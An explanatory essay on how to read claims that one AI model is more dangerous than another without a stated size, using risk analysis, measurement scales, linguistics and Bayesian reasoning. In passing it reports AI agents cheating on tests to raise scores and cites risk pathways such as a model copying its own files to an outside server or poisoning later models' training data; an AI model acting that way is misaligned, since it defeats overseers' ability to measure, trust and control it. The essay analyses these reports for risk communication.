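# Interpreting claims that one AI system is more dangerous than another when no magnitude is given

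## The parts of a risk comparison

A comparative risk claim is a statement that one thing is more or less dangerous than another, without a size for the difference. Developers, regulators and commentators often make such claims about AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, rated the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "Very low, but higher than for previous models." The rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a sixty-page assessment of the harm the model might do by acting in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic put no probability on the rating, either in the overview or in the closing assessment. (The adjective has since moved up to "low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model.)

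Someone who has to act on a claim that one AI system is more dangerous than another, for example by deciding whether the model may edit a company's code overnight unsupervised, has only a description and a ranking. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, writes that qualitative assessments usually describe a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk, and objects that neither form supports a rational choice between risks. A security team that can fix the larger of two weaknesses for $1 million, or the smaller one for $100,000, needs to know how much they differ in size.

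### Harm, probability and period

Risk is the probability and severity of a named harm over a stated period. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the fullest version of this idea in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, written with nuclear power stations in mind. They say a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each scenario s gets a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the list of these triplets, R = {(s, p, x)}. Since nobody can think of every scenario, they add a final category for everything the analysts have missed and ask what probability to assign to it.

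Anthropic's assessment partly fits this structure. It lists six scenarios, or "pathways", including poisoning the training data of later models and copying the model's own files to an outside server. Anthropic argues that these and similar pathways cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It graded the factors that limit each pathway as "weak" or "moderate", rather than giving the probabilities that Kaplan and Garrick would want.

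Many of the harms at issue have never happened, so there is no record of how often they occur. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, a count over repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. They relate the two using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who is exactly as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632. On this reading, a 1% chance that a model contributes to some disaster this year is the confidence one would have in drawing one of ten particular coupons.

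### Model A and Model B

In this example, a speaker compares two hypothetical AI models, A and B, by the risk that an attacker uses AI to help black out a large city for more than a day within a year. Model A is the reference model, the one B is compared against. The baseline is the level of risk the comparison starts from, which here is the chance of such a blackout in a year when A is the model on the market.

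"B is more dangerous than A" is true whether the annual chance of a blackout rises from 1 in 1,000,000 with A to 2 in 1,000,000 with B, or from 1% to 5%. The two standard measures of the gap are the risk ratio and the risk difference. The risk ratio is one risk divided by the other, so "twice as likely" is a ratio of 2. The risk difference is one risk minus the other, in percentage points or cases per year. The table also gives expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, assuming a blackout costs $10 billion. All the figures in the table are invented.

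| | Model A | Model B | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Extra expected harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pair | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 2 in 1,000,000 a year | 2 | 0.0001 percentage points | $10,000 a year |
| High pair | 1% a year | 5% a year | 5 | 4 percentage points | $400 million a year |

The two ratios are close, but the difference in the high pair is 40,000 times the difference in the low pair. Switching from A to B causes, on average, one extra blackout every million years in the low pair and one every 25 years in the high pair.

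A ratio is of little use without its baseline. In a footnote to the April assessment, Anthropic gave a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm. That is a ratio of at least 1.5, but the footnote doesn't include a baseline. A 50% rise would add 5 percentage points to a baseline of 10%, but only 0.005 percentage points to a baseline of 0.01%.

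A percentage increase in risk can be ambiguous, because people use the percent sign for both differences and proportions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Suppose the risk starts at 1%. If the increase is a difference, the new risk is 1.01%, whereas if it is a proportion, the new risk is 1.0001% and the increase is a hundred times smaller. Elsewhere, the paper gives an example limit in percentage points, which removes the ambiguity.

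Ratios also depend on the length of the period. If the annual chances in the high pair hold steady and the years are independent, the chance of at least one blackout in ten years is 9.6% with A and 40.1% with B. Going from one year to ten lowers the ratio from 5 to about 4.2 but raises the difference from 4 percentage points to more than 30.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly the least inclined to act against its developer's intentions, and its riskiest. Both can be true because Anthropic's method splits risk into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model attempts something harmful in 4 of every 1,000 opportunities and succeeds 1% of the time, while a newer one attempts it in 2 of every 1,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The newer model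 attempts harm half as often but succeeds five times as often, so it is 2.5 times as dangerous (0.5 × 5). Someone told only that the newer model is "better aligned" could easily conclude that it is less dangerous.

### Marginal risk, expected harm and thresholds

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. In the high pair, if attackers would cause the blackout in 0.9% of years with no AI at all (another invented number), Model A adds 0.1 percentage points and Model B adds 4.1. B is then 5 times as dangerous as A when measured by total risk, but 41 times as dangerous when measured by marginal risk.

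The world without a given AI system can be defined in different ways. In its documents, Anthropic compares against a world that contains other companies' models. In April it used "marginal" for the risk its systems add beyond those of other developers, and "absolute" for the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. It judged that the rating held in both senses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, also uses "absolute" for the risk left over after safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small, which can easily happen if several competitors already sell something just as dangerous.

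Expected harm combines probability and severity into one number, so any two risks can be compared. Kaplan and Garrick think this loses too much information. Consider two more invented models. Model C has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 million. Model D has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 million a year for each, yet few people would call the two risks the same. C is far more likely to cause an accident costing more than $5 million, but only D can cause one costing more than $1 billion. Kaplan and Garrick draw such risks as curves that show the chance of exceeding each level of damage. When two curves cross, as these do, they hold that neither risk can readily be called bigger. Paté-Cornell similarly notes that an expected value may serve someone who cares about average losses, but a risk-averse decision-maker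 gives more weight to the extremes. Whether one system is more dangerous than another can therefore lack a definite answer until the speaker specifies the kind and size of harm.

Risk claims can also use words in place of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Expected harm is the product of probability and severity, but the claim gives a value for neither.

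A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an action is not allowed. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. If that figure were the annual limit on blackout risk, both models in the low pair would pass and both in the high pair would fail. The decision would be the same for A and B within each pair, even though B is more dangerous. The ordering would matter for the high pair if the limit were 2% a year, because A would pass and B would fail.

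### Which arithmetic an ordering allows

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information the scale is meant to convey. The lowest type uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. The other three types matter for risk.

An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, gives an order but does not define the distances between its steps. Verbal risk ratings such as "very low", "low" and "high" form an ordinal scale. Any numbers that keep the order are equally valid scores for these ratings, so differences, ratios and averages of the scores have no fixed meaning. Suppose one developer has a model rated "very low" and another rated "high", while a rival has two models rated "low". Scoring the ratings 1, 2 and 3 gives both developers an average of 2. Scoring them 1, 2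 and 10 keeps the same order but gives averages of 5.5 and 2. Stevens wrote that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal in size.

An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit, so one can compare differences and take averages. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the ratio changes with the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

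A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so one value can be described as twice another. Annual probability of harm, expected deaths and expected dollar losses are all measured on ratio scales. An annual probability of zero, for example, means that the harm cannot happen. Risk ratios and risk differences are therefore meaningful. A claim that one AI system is more dangerous than another, with no magnitude given, conveys only which risk is greater, so it is the same claim whether both risks are low or both are high.

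Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rules from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that scale types are a bad guide to choosing statistical methods. They retell a 1953 story by Lord, in which a professor is accused of selling the freshman class unusually low football numbers. A statistician averages the shirt numbers, which is a useful way to test the accusation. Stevens himself conceded that averages his rules forbid often give useful results. This is a fair objection to banning a calculation in advance, and someone may have a good reason to average risk labels for a rough screening. But no statistical method can recover the distance between two labels if nobody recorded it.

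Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages fit none of Stevens's types well, because they have a limit at both ends. The upper limit restricts risk comparisons, because a risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline probability. If A has a 1% chance of bringing about the harm, B can be at most 100 times as likely to do so. If A has a 40% chance, B can be at most 2.5 times as likely. B cannot be five times as likely as A when A's chance is above 20%.

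### What a complete claim contains

A complete claim that B is more dangerous than A states:

1. the two things under comparison, down to the version and the product;
2. the harm, with a minimum size;
3. the conditions of use and the safeguards, such as who has access, for which tasks, and with which filters and monitors running;
4. the period;
5. the baseline;
6. the size of the difference, as a ratio or in percentage points;
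7. the uncertainty about all of these numbers.

The conditions of use can reverse the order without any change in the models. In a hypothetical case where B is half as likely as A to cause harm on a single task, but customers give it ten times as many tasks, B is safer per task but roughly five times as dangerous per year, assuming the risks are small. Units matter for the same reason. American aviation rules limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and converting that limit to accidents per year requires knowing how many hours planes fly.

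Uncertainty is the part that speakers most often leave out, but Kaplan and Garrick treat it as part of the risk itself. They draw a family of curves for each system instead of one, so that a reader can see, for instance, the accident frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the system will not exceed. Analysts had introduced relative risk to compare designs when they had little confidence in the figures for either one. Kaplan and Garrick called it an "awkward notion" and argued that analysts could compare the two families of curves directly, without a separate concept.

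The full claim for the high pair, with invented numbers, might read as follows. If Model B were released to the public with its misuse filters on, the chance over the following year of an AI-assisted blackout of a large city lasting more than a day would be 5% (plausible range 2% to 12%), compared with 1% (0.3% to 4%) if Model A stayed on the market under the same conditions.

Anthropic's April rating and the assessment around it include several of these parts. The newer model is named, and "previous models" presumably includes its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The harm is a significantly harmful outcome that the model's own misaligned actions substantially enable. Anthropic described the uses and safeguards at length, and it expressed its uncertainty in words, as "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways. The rating has no time period, numerical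 baseline or size for the difference. It would be true whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold, provided that both levels still counted as "very low".

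## What "more dangerous than" says and what listeners add

### The literal meaning

Linguists analyse "more dangerous than" in the same way as "taller than". On the most common account, an adjective such as "tall" relates a person to degrees on a scale of height. Someone who is six feet tall is also tall to every lower degree, such as five feet, so the comparison uses the highest degree that each person reaches. Morzycki (2013), in *Comparatives and Their Kin*, a draft textbook chapter, gives the meaning of "Floyd is taller than Clyde" roughly as follows:

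max{d : Floyd is tall to degree d} > max{d : Clyde is tall to degree d}

"B is more dangerous than A" is true if B's danger exceeds A's by any amount, even one chance in a billion.

A speaker can state the size of the gap with a measure phrase. "Floyd is three inches taller than Clyde" means that Floyd's height minus Clyde's is at least three inches, whereas "Floyd is taller than Clyde" sets no minimum. Multiples are less clear. Morzycki points out that "two times taller" could mean at least twice as tall or more than twice as tall. If a model has a 1% chance of causing some harm, one that is "two times more dangerous" might have a 2% chance, or a 3% chance if the listener adds twice the 1% to the original 1%. "Twice as dangerous" avoids this ambiguity.

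The words after "than" give the other side of the comparison, and English lets speakers leave out much of it. In Morzycki's example, "Greta deloused her ferret more often than Clyde", Clyde may be someone else who deloused the ferret or someone else Greta deloused. "Model B deceived its testers more often than Model A" has the same two readings. "More dangerous than any earlier model" compares the new model with the most dangerous earlier one, just as "taller than any linguist" means taller than the tallest linguist. The new model can therefore be only slightly more dangerous than that earlier model and far more dangerous than most of the others.

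Speakers can also drop the "than" phrase, as advertisers do when they call a product "safer", leaving the listener to guess which model is the comparison. Suppose a company's new model has a 3% chance of causing some harm within a year, its old model has a 2% chance and a rival's model has a 6% chance. "Our new model is safer" is true if the company means safer than the rival's model, but false if it means safer than its own old one. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs the comparison with the old model.

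In everyday speech, small differences often don't count. The chair of a hiring committee can call two CVs equally good without claiming that one more class taught would have broken the tie. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, use this example to suggest that comparatives can have coarse meanings, though they also consider the simpler explanation that the chair is speaking loosely. On a coarse meaning, the speaker divides the scale into a few ranges and uses "more" only for things in different ranges. A safety team that sorts models into three broad groups might deny that B is more dangerous than A, while a team that compares test scores to the decimal point affirms it. A listener can't tell from the words alone which kind of scale the speaker has in mind.

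### More dangerous in which respect

Unlike height, danger has several dimensions. An AI model might help criminals break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or damage its own operator's systems, and each of these harms has its own probability and severity. Model E might be more dangerous than Model F for cyberattacks but less dangerous for biological weapons.

Philosophers call such adjectives multidimensional. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, use "healthy" as their main example. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on her heart, her muscles and joints, her freedom from disease and so on, and on how one combines these into an overall verdict. They call a rule for combining them an aggregation function. It turns rankings of people on each dimension into one overall ranking, much as a voting rule turns many voters' rankings into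 a single result. D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules. They argue that more than one aggregation function will often be acceptable, and that comparisons such as "healthier than" are therefore often vague.

Whether one AI system is more dangerous than another can depend on how different harms are weighed against each other. In an invented example, system E adds $400 million in expected losses from cyberattacks and 2 expected deaths from biological misuse over a year, while system F adds $100 million and 20 deaths. Ranking the two overall requires deciding how large a financial loss is as bad as one death.

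| Value placed on one death | Model E | Model F | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $420 million | $300 million | E |
| $20 million | $440 million | $500 million | F |

The order reverses at a value of about $16.7 million per death, so two experts could agree on every fact about the two models and still disagree about which is more dangerous. If F were worse than E on both counts, that value would not affect the order.

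Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call Comparability, which holds that for any two things an adjective can sensibly describe, either one has more of the quality than the other or they have it equally. On this view, either one of E and F is more dangerous than the other or they are equally dangerous, even if nobody can work out which is true.

Many philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit, for example, held that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which is worse, because no scale fixes how much length matters relative to intensity. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang give a more elaborate argument based on small improvements. Their example compares careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer, but the argument also works for AI models. Suppose that neither E nor F is more dangerous than the other, and that a developer then makes E very slightly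 better at cyberattacks. The improved version is more dangerous than E. If E and F had been exactly equal, the improved version would also be more dangerous than F. But it seems odd that such a tiny change could settle a comparison between such different models, so E and F can't have been equal. Since neither is more dangerous and they are not equal, they are incomparable.

Dorr and colleagues offer two main arguments against incomparability. One is that people treat "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" as a reason to conclude that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Yet people see no gap in the reasoning, even though the quality of a paper has many dimensions.

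The other argument starts from the principle that a dangerous model is always more dangerous than one that isn't. In a row of models that differ by tiny steps, from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, a model that counts as dangerous stands somewhere next to one that doesn't. If differences of kind make models incomparable, some third model with a very different mix of abilities should be incomparable with both neighbours. But if the third model is dangerous, it is more dangerous than the neighbour that isn't, and if it is not dangerous, the dangerous neighbour is more dangerous than it. So no model can be incomparable with both. Defenders of incomparability could reply that it disappears only at the border between "dangerous" and "not dangerous", but this looks arbitrary, and they would have to say the same about "very dangerous", "extremely dangerous" and so on.

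Dorr and colleagues blame vagueness for the many comparisons that seem to have no answer. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, meaning that he is a borderline case. Similarly, someone who says that neither model is more dangerous may only mean that neither is definitely more dangerous. Chang had already rejected this explanation, arguing that people may settle a borderline case of baldness however they like, whereas someone torn between two careers still faces a real question about which is better. Dorr and colleagues answer that people are just as puzzled about which careers count as good, and "good" is plainly vague. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the argument from good and not-good things and maintain that some things may be incomparable in value.

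Accepting or rejecting comparability means giving up an intuition. Comparability requires a correct exchange rate between very different harms, or at least a true overall ranking that no one can identify. Rejecting it means accepting that a dangerous model may not be more dangerous than a harmless one, or else adding arbitrary borders. The argument from dangerous and harmless neighbours holds however one weights the different harms.

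The dispute matters little to someone who has to act on the comparison. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine a series of possible Suzys, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before, and compare them with Bill, who has better muscles and joints. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the final one is healthier, but there is no clear point where this changes. Similarly, when neither AI system is clearly more dangerous overall, "F is more dangerous than E" mostly reflects how much importance the speaker gives to each kind of danger. A listener with different priorities needs the separate figures for cyberattacks and biology.

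### From "more dangerous" to "dangerous"

"John is taller than Sue, although he is not tall" makes sense. "B is more dangerous than A, although it is not dangerous" should too, because a comparative ranks two things on a scale without indicating where on the scale either one falls.

Someone who hears only that one AI system is more dangerous than another may conclude that the first is dangerous. In experiments reported in *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, Brasoveanu and Rett (2017) found that, contrary to the usual view among linguists, participants were willing to infer from sentences like "Sue is taller than Bill" that Sue is tall. They also concluded that this implication is better understood as a matter of degree than as simply present or absent.

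With some adjectives, "B is more X than A" does imply that B is X. Morzycki notes that if one surface is more opaque than another, it is opaque, and if one cough syrup is sweeter than another, it is sweet. Whether "dangerous" works this way depends on what counts as dangerous. If any risk at all is enough, the inference holds but is trivial, because A's risk can't be below zero and B's is higher. If "dangerous" means risky enough to worry about, the inference fails. Anthropic's April rating, "Very low, but higher than for previous models", helps prevent this mistake by giving a level alongside the comparison. A headline that kept only "higher than for previous models" could lead readers to think the risk was high enough to worry about.

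The standard for the plain adjective can also shift from one thing to the next. Dorr and colleagues give the example of a $6 coffee that counts as expensive, because it is expensive for a coffee, and a $7 sandwich that doesn't. Similarly, a reviewer might call a small model that runs on a phone "dangerous", meaning dangerous for its size, and call a much larger model "not dangerous" by the standards of large models. It doesn't follow that the small model is more dangerous than the large one.

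"A is less dangerous than B" is true exactly when "B is more dangerous than A" is true, but the negated forms have different overtones. Dorr and colleagues observe that "Beethoven is no better than Bach" suggests that Bach isn't all that good, while "Beethoven is no less accomplished than Bach" suggests that Bach is quite accomplished. By analogy, "B is no more dangerous than A" suggests that A is fairly safe, and "B is no less dangerous than A" suggests that A is a serious threat. Both could be true of two models with the same risk.

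These negated forms also tend to suggest equality. Strictly, "B is no more dangerous than A" is true even if B is far safer, but many listeners will take it to mean that the two are about equally dangerous. Listeners also tend to hear equality in "B is as dangerous as A", which strictly means "at least as dangerous as" and so is true even if B is much worse.

### Which risk is higher

Listeners can also misunderstand which harm is meant. In 2020, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) told the public that some people, including those aged 70 or older, were "at increased risk" from coronavirus. The NHS meant that these people were more likely to become severely ill if they caught the virus. *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19* (Holford, Juanchich and Sirota, 2022) investigated whether people also took it to mean that these groups were more likely to catch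 the virus, for which there was no consistent evidence.

The researchers ran five online studies with UK residents, each with 396 to 474 participants. In the first three, participants answered "yes", "no" or "I do not know" to each of three possible meanings of "increased risk": a greater chance of catching the virus, of carrying it and of needing hospital treatment.

| Study | Participants | Greater chance of hospital treatment (intended) | Greater chance of infection (not intended) |
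|---|---|---|---|
| 1, early April 2020 | 396 | 95% | 56% |
| 2, late April 2020 | 399 | 96% | 55% |
| 3, July 2020 | 432 | 95% | 60% |

Nearly everyone understood the intended meaning, but over half added the other one. The list of options may have inflated these figures by prompting people to agree with readings they would never have thought of. But the participants' estimates suggest the confusion was real. In the first study, before they saw the list, participants estimated the chance that a person over 70 would catch the virus in the next 30 days. Those who later accepted the infection reading gave an average of 47%, compared with 33% among the rest.

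Holford and colleagues also suspected that drawing attention to one group's higher risk would make everyone else's risk seem lower. In each of these studies, they showed the health service's message to a randomly chosen half of the participants. In the first study, among people who accepted the infection reading, those who saw the message put the chance of infection for children and younger adults at 27%, compared with 35% among those who didn't. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The second study found a similar but weaker pattern for children, and the third found a slight difference in the other direction. There is therefore little evidence that telling people one group is at higher risk lowers their estimates for others.

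Clearer wording had mixed results. In the fourth study, in February 2021, 474 participants saw either the original message or one that specified an increased risk of developing severe symptoms. The infection reading was accepted by 53% of those who saw the original and 46% of those who saw the clearer version, a difference that could be due to chance. With either message, participants estimated that older adults were about 15 percentage points more likely than children to catch the virus.

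The fifth study used a fictional virus called Xora, which put men at increased risk. Of the participants who read a vague message, 74% accepted the infection reading, compared with 19% of those who read a specific one. On average, the vague-message group estimated the chance of infection at 43% for men and 30% for women. The specific-message group estimated 38% and 35%, close to the 36% and 34% estimated by a third group that read no message.

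Holford and colleagues think the fourth study failed because participants had already heard the vague version for almost a year. That is plausible, but the wording may also have contributed. According to their summary, the specific message about Xora stated both that men and women were equally likely to catch it and which risk differed. Ruling out the wrong reading may work better than only stating the right one.

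"Model B poses a higher cyber risk than Model A" has a similar ambiguity. It could mean that attacks will be more frequent with B, that each attack will do more damage, or both. The meaning also affects the right response, since a company might use better filters against more frequent attacks and better backups against more damaging ones. Holford and colleagues did not test claims about AI, so we don't know how many people would confuse the two meanings.

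### How big a gap listeners assume

Listeners turn comparative words into quantities, much as they do with words like "rare". The gap that a word such as "better" leads them to assume is called the comparison-suggested difference. Bloomfield and Choplin (2009), in *What it means to be “better”*, trace the idea to Rusiecki (1985), who found that people gave fairly consistent answers about how much difference a word like "taller" implied, such as around two to five inches for women's heights.

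Researchers measure the comparison-suggested difference by asking people for numbers that fit a comparison and taking the gap between the median answer and the starting value. Choplin had put it at two inches for "taller" applied to women. To measure it for "better", Bloomfield and Choplin asked 15 people to imagine a 50-question test on Illinois driving rules and estimate their own score, then estimate the average person's score, assuming their own was "better". The median gap was 17%.

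According to the theory, a comparative word shifts people's estimates towards the size of difference it implies. Suppose Beth is 5 feet 4 inches tall and someone describes Jane as taller, which implies that Jane is about 5 feet 6. People will tend to underestimate Jane's height if she is really 5 feet 7 and overestimate it if she is really 5 feet 5.

Bloomfield and Choplin tested this on 116 people approached in public places around Chicago. Each person first estimated their own score on the driving test, and the average estimate was about 40 out of 50. The experimenter then told one group that the average person had scored 25% below the participant's own estimate, a larger gap than "better" implies. The other group heard that the average person had scored only two questions below their estimate, a smaller gap than "better" implies. Participants chose whether to describe themselves as "better"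 than the average person or "approximately the same", and then estimated their own score again.

As predicted, people lowered their estimates when the gap was large and raised them when it was small. Among those who chose "better", estimates fell by an average of 1.8 questions with the large gap and rose by 1.3 with the small one. These shifts are modest, and because participants picked their own words, those who chose "better" may have differed from the others in other ways. People who chose "approximately the same" hardly changed their estimates with the small gap, which fits the theory, but with the large gap they lowered them about as much as those who chose "better".

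A preliminary study is stronger evidence about wording because it assigned the words at random. Sixty people estimated how many advertisements they had seen in the past 24 hours, averaging about 172. The experimenter told them that the average American sees roughly 3,000, and added either that they might see "a few less" or "a lot less". In an earlier test with a separate group, "a few less" implied a median gap of 300 and "a lot less" implied a median gap of 1,750.

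| Phrase | Implied gap | Implied number of ads | Average first estimate | Average second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a few less" | 300 | 2,700 | about 172 | 1,513 |
| "a lot less" | 1,750 | 1,250 | about 172 | 655 |

Both groups moved roughly halfway from their first estimate to the number the phrase implied. Some of that movement probably came from hearing the figure of 3,000. No group heard the figure without a phrase, so the study can't separate the two effects. But both groups heard the same figure, and the group that heard "a few less" gave a final estimate of the number of ads more than twice as high as the group that heard "a lot less".

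The choice of reference point also mattered. In a further experiment with 89 people, the comparison was with the average resident of either Chicago or London, who in both cases scored four questions below the participant's own estimate. Participants rated the Londoner as much less similar to themselves. They raised their own estimates by an average of 1.8 questions after the comparison with London and lowered them after the comparison with Chicago.

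None of these experiments involved AI or the probability of a disaster, and the comparison-suggested difference for "more dangerous" could be quite unlike the one for "better". If the same mechanism applies, listeners would overestimate some differences in risk and underestimate others. In an invented example, listeners take "more dangerous" to mean about twice the risk and know that Model A has a 1% chance a year of causing some harm, so they estimate Model B's chance at around 2%. If B's true figure is 1.1%, they have overestimated the added risk tenfold, and if it is 5%, they have underestimated the added risk by three quarters.

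It also matters whether people think of the implied gap as a proportion or as a fixed amount. Bloomfield and Choplin measured it as a percentage for test scores and as a number for advertisements, and both have familiar ranges. But few people have a similar sense of the annual chance of a catastrophe. If A's risk is 1 in 1,000,000, a listener who assumes that "more dangerous" means double will estimate B's risk at 2 in 1,000,000. A listener who assumes it means one percentage point more will estimate B's risk at about 1 in 100, roughly 5,000 times the first listener's estimate.

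## How much information a bare ordering carries

### Updating on the claim

The gap that listeners infer from "more dangerous" should depend mostly on what they already know about the two systems. A Bayesian listener starts with a probability for each possible ratio of B's risk to A's. On hearing that B is more dangerous, the listener rules out all ratios of 1 or less and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 100%.

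Logarithms make this easier because they treat "ten times as dangerous" and "a tenth as dangerous" as equal steps in opposite directions. The base-10 logarithm is 1 for a ratio of 10, −1 for a ratio of one tenth, and 0 for equal risks. If the listener's beliefs about this logarithm follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0, the listener thinks either model is equally likely to be the more dangerous one. The standard deviation, s, measures how far apart the two risks might be. If s is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that B is between a tenth and ten times as dangerous as A. If s is 0.1, as it might be for two near-identical versions of one model, there is the same chance that B is between 0.8 and 1.26 times as dangerous as A.

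Learning that B is more dangerous removes the lower half of the curve and doubles the height of the upper half. The values of s in this table are invented.

| s before the claim | Median ratio after it | 90% range after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 9.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.2 to 91 |

The same sentence supports a rise of about 17% in the first row and nearly a fivefold rise in the last.

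Test results give a rough idea of realistic values for s. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes how often AI agents cheat to get a higher score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The typical gap between two of these models corresponds to an s of about 1.1, though the article picked out the best and worst performers, which exaggerates the spread. The UK's AI Security Institute found much smaller gaps in its cybersecurity tests, corresponding to an s of about 0.1. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. "Cheats more" therefore suggests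 a much bigger gap for two models from the first group than for two from the second. Cheating in a test is not the same as causing harm, so neither value of s applies directly to claims about danger.

The claim that B is more dangerous than A is also evidence about A. A listener who already knows A's risk well will revise only their estimate for B. But suppose, as an invented example, that the listener is equally unsure about both risks and treats them as independent, with each centred on 1 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of 1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. After the claim, the central estimate for B rises to about 1 in 27,000 and the one for A falls to about 1 in 370,000. So when a company calls its new model more dangerous than its old one, people have some reason to lower their estimate of the old model's risk.

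### Counting the information in bits

In information theory, the less a listener expected a true statement, the more information it carries. A statement expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds carries one bit. If the listener had no idea whether model A or model B was more dangerous, a reliable statement that B is worse carries exactly 1 bit. If the listener was already 95% sure that B was worse, the same statement carries about 0.07 bits.

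The bit count limits how much a bare ordering should raise a listener's alarm. Learning that a statement is true can multiply the probability of anything by at most 1/p, where p is the probability the listener gave the statement beforehand. At even odds the limit is a doubling, so someone who saw a 1% chance that B would cause a disaster should not go above 2% on learning only that B is the more dangerous model. If the listener was already 95% sure of the ordering, the limit is a relative rise of about 5%. As an invented example, suppose s, the standard deviation of the log10 danger ratio, is 0.3 and the listener is 95% sure that B is worse. The median ratio is then about 3.1, and confirmation moves it to about 3.3. Learning that B is safer would carry 4.3 bits and overturn the estimate.

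A claim from a less reliable source carries less information. If the listener starts at even odds and the source is right 80% of the time, the claim carries about 0.28 bits. With s = 1, the median ratio after the claim is about 3.1, compared with 4.7 for a perfectly reliable source.

Some rankings are little better than a guess. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 claims that a model beats the one ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test accuracy, and found that 391 lacked statistical support. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. At that gap, someone with no other information should be about 57% confident that the higher-ranked model is really better, so the ranking carries roughly a hundredth of a bit.

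Saying how much more dangerous one system is can add more information than saying which one is more dangerous. With s = 1, "B is three to ten times as dangerous as A" carries about 2.7 bits, and the order accounts for 1 of them.

A full ranking of five models carries at most 6.9 bits, because there are 120 possible orders and log₂(120) is about 6.9. Five models make ten pairs, but the ranking carries less than 10 bits because some comparisons follow from others. If C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test of cheating by AI models, the best model cheated 11% of the time and the next best 39%, while Gemini and Grok were only three points apart at 75% and 78%.

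A long ranking, unlike a single comparison, can give a listener a fairly good numerical estimate of a model's risk if they know how risk is distributed across models in general. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) proves that a complete ranking of many independent items comes close to disclosing every item's value. Being the more dangerous of two randomly chosen models puts a model at the 67th percentile on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentile points. Ranking 75th among 99 randomly chosen models, counting up from the least dangerous, puts it at the 75th percentile on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The listener can then convert that percentile into an estimated level of risk.

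### Speakers who choose what to report

The listener learns which risk is greater and also that somebody chose to mention it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that this choice is part of the evidence, so the listener has to ask what kind of speaker would make the statement and when. Suppose a safety team calls one model more dangerous than another only if it thinks the risk is at least twice as high. Its claim then implies a median ratio of 7.5 instead of 4.7 when s is 1, and 2.1 instead of 1.17 when s is 0.1. The rule that no probability can more than double no longer applies, because the listener has learned more than the order.

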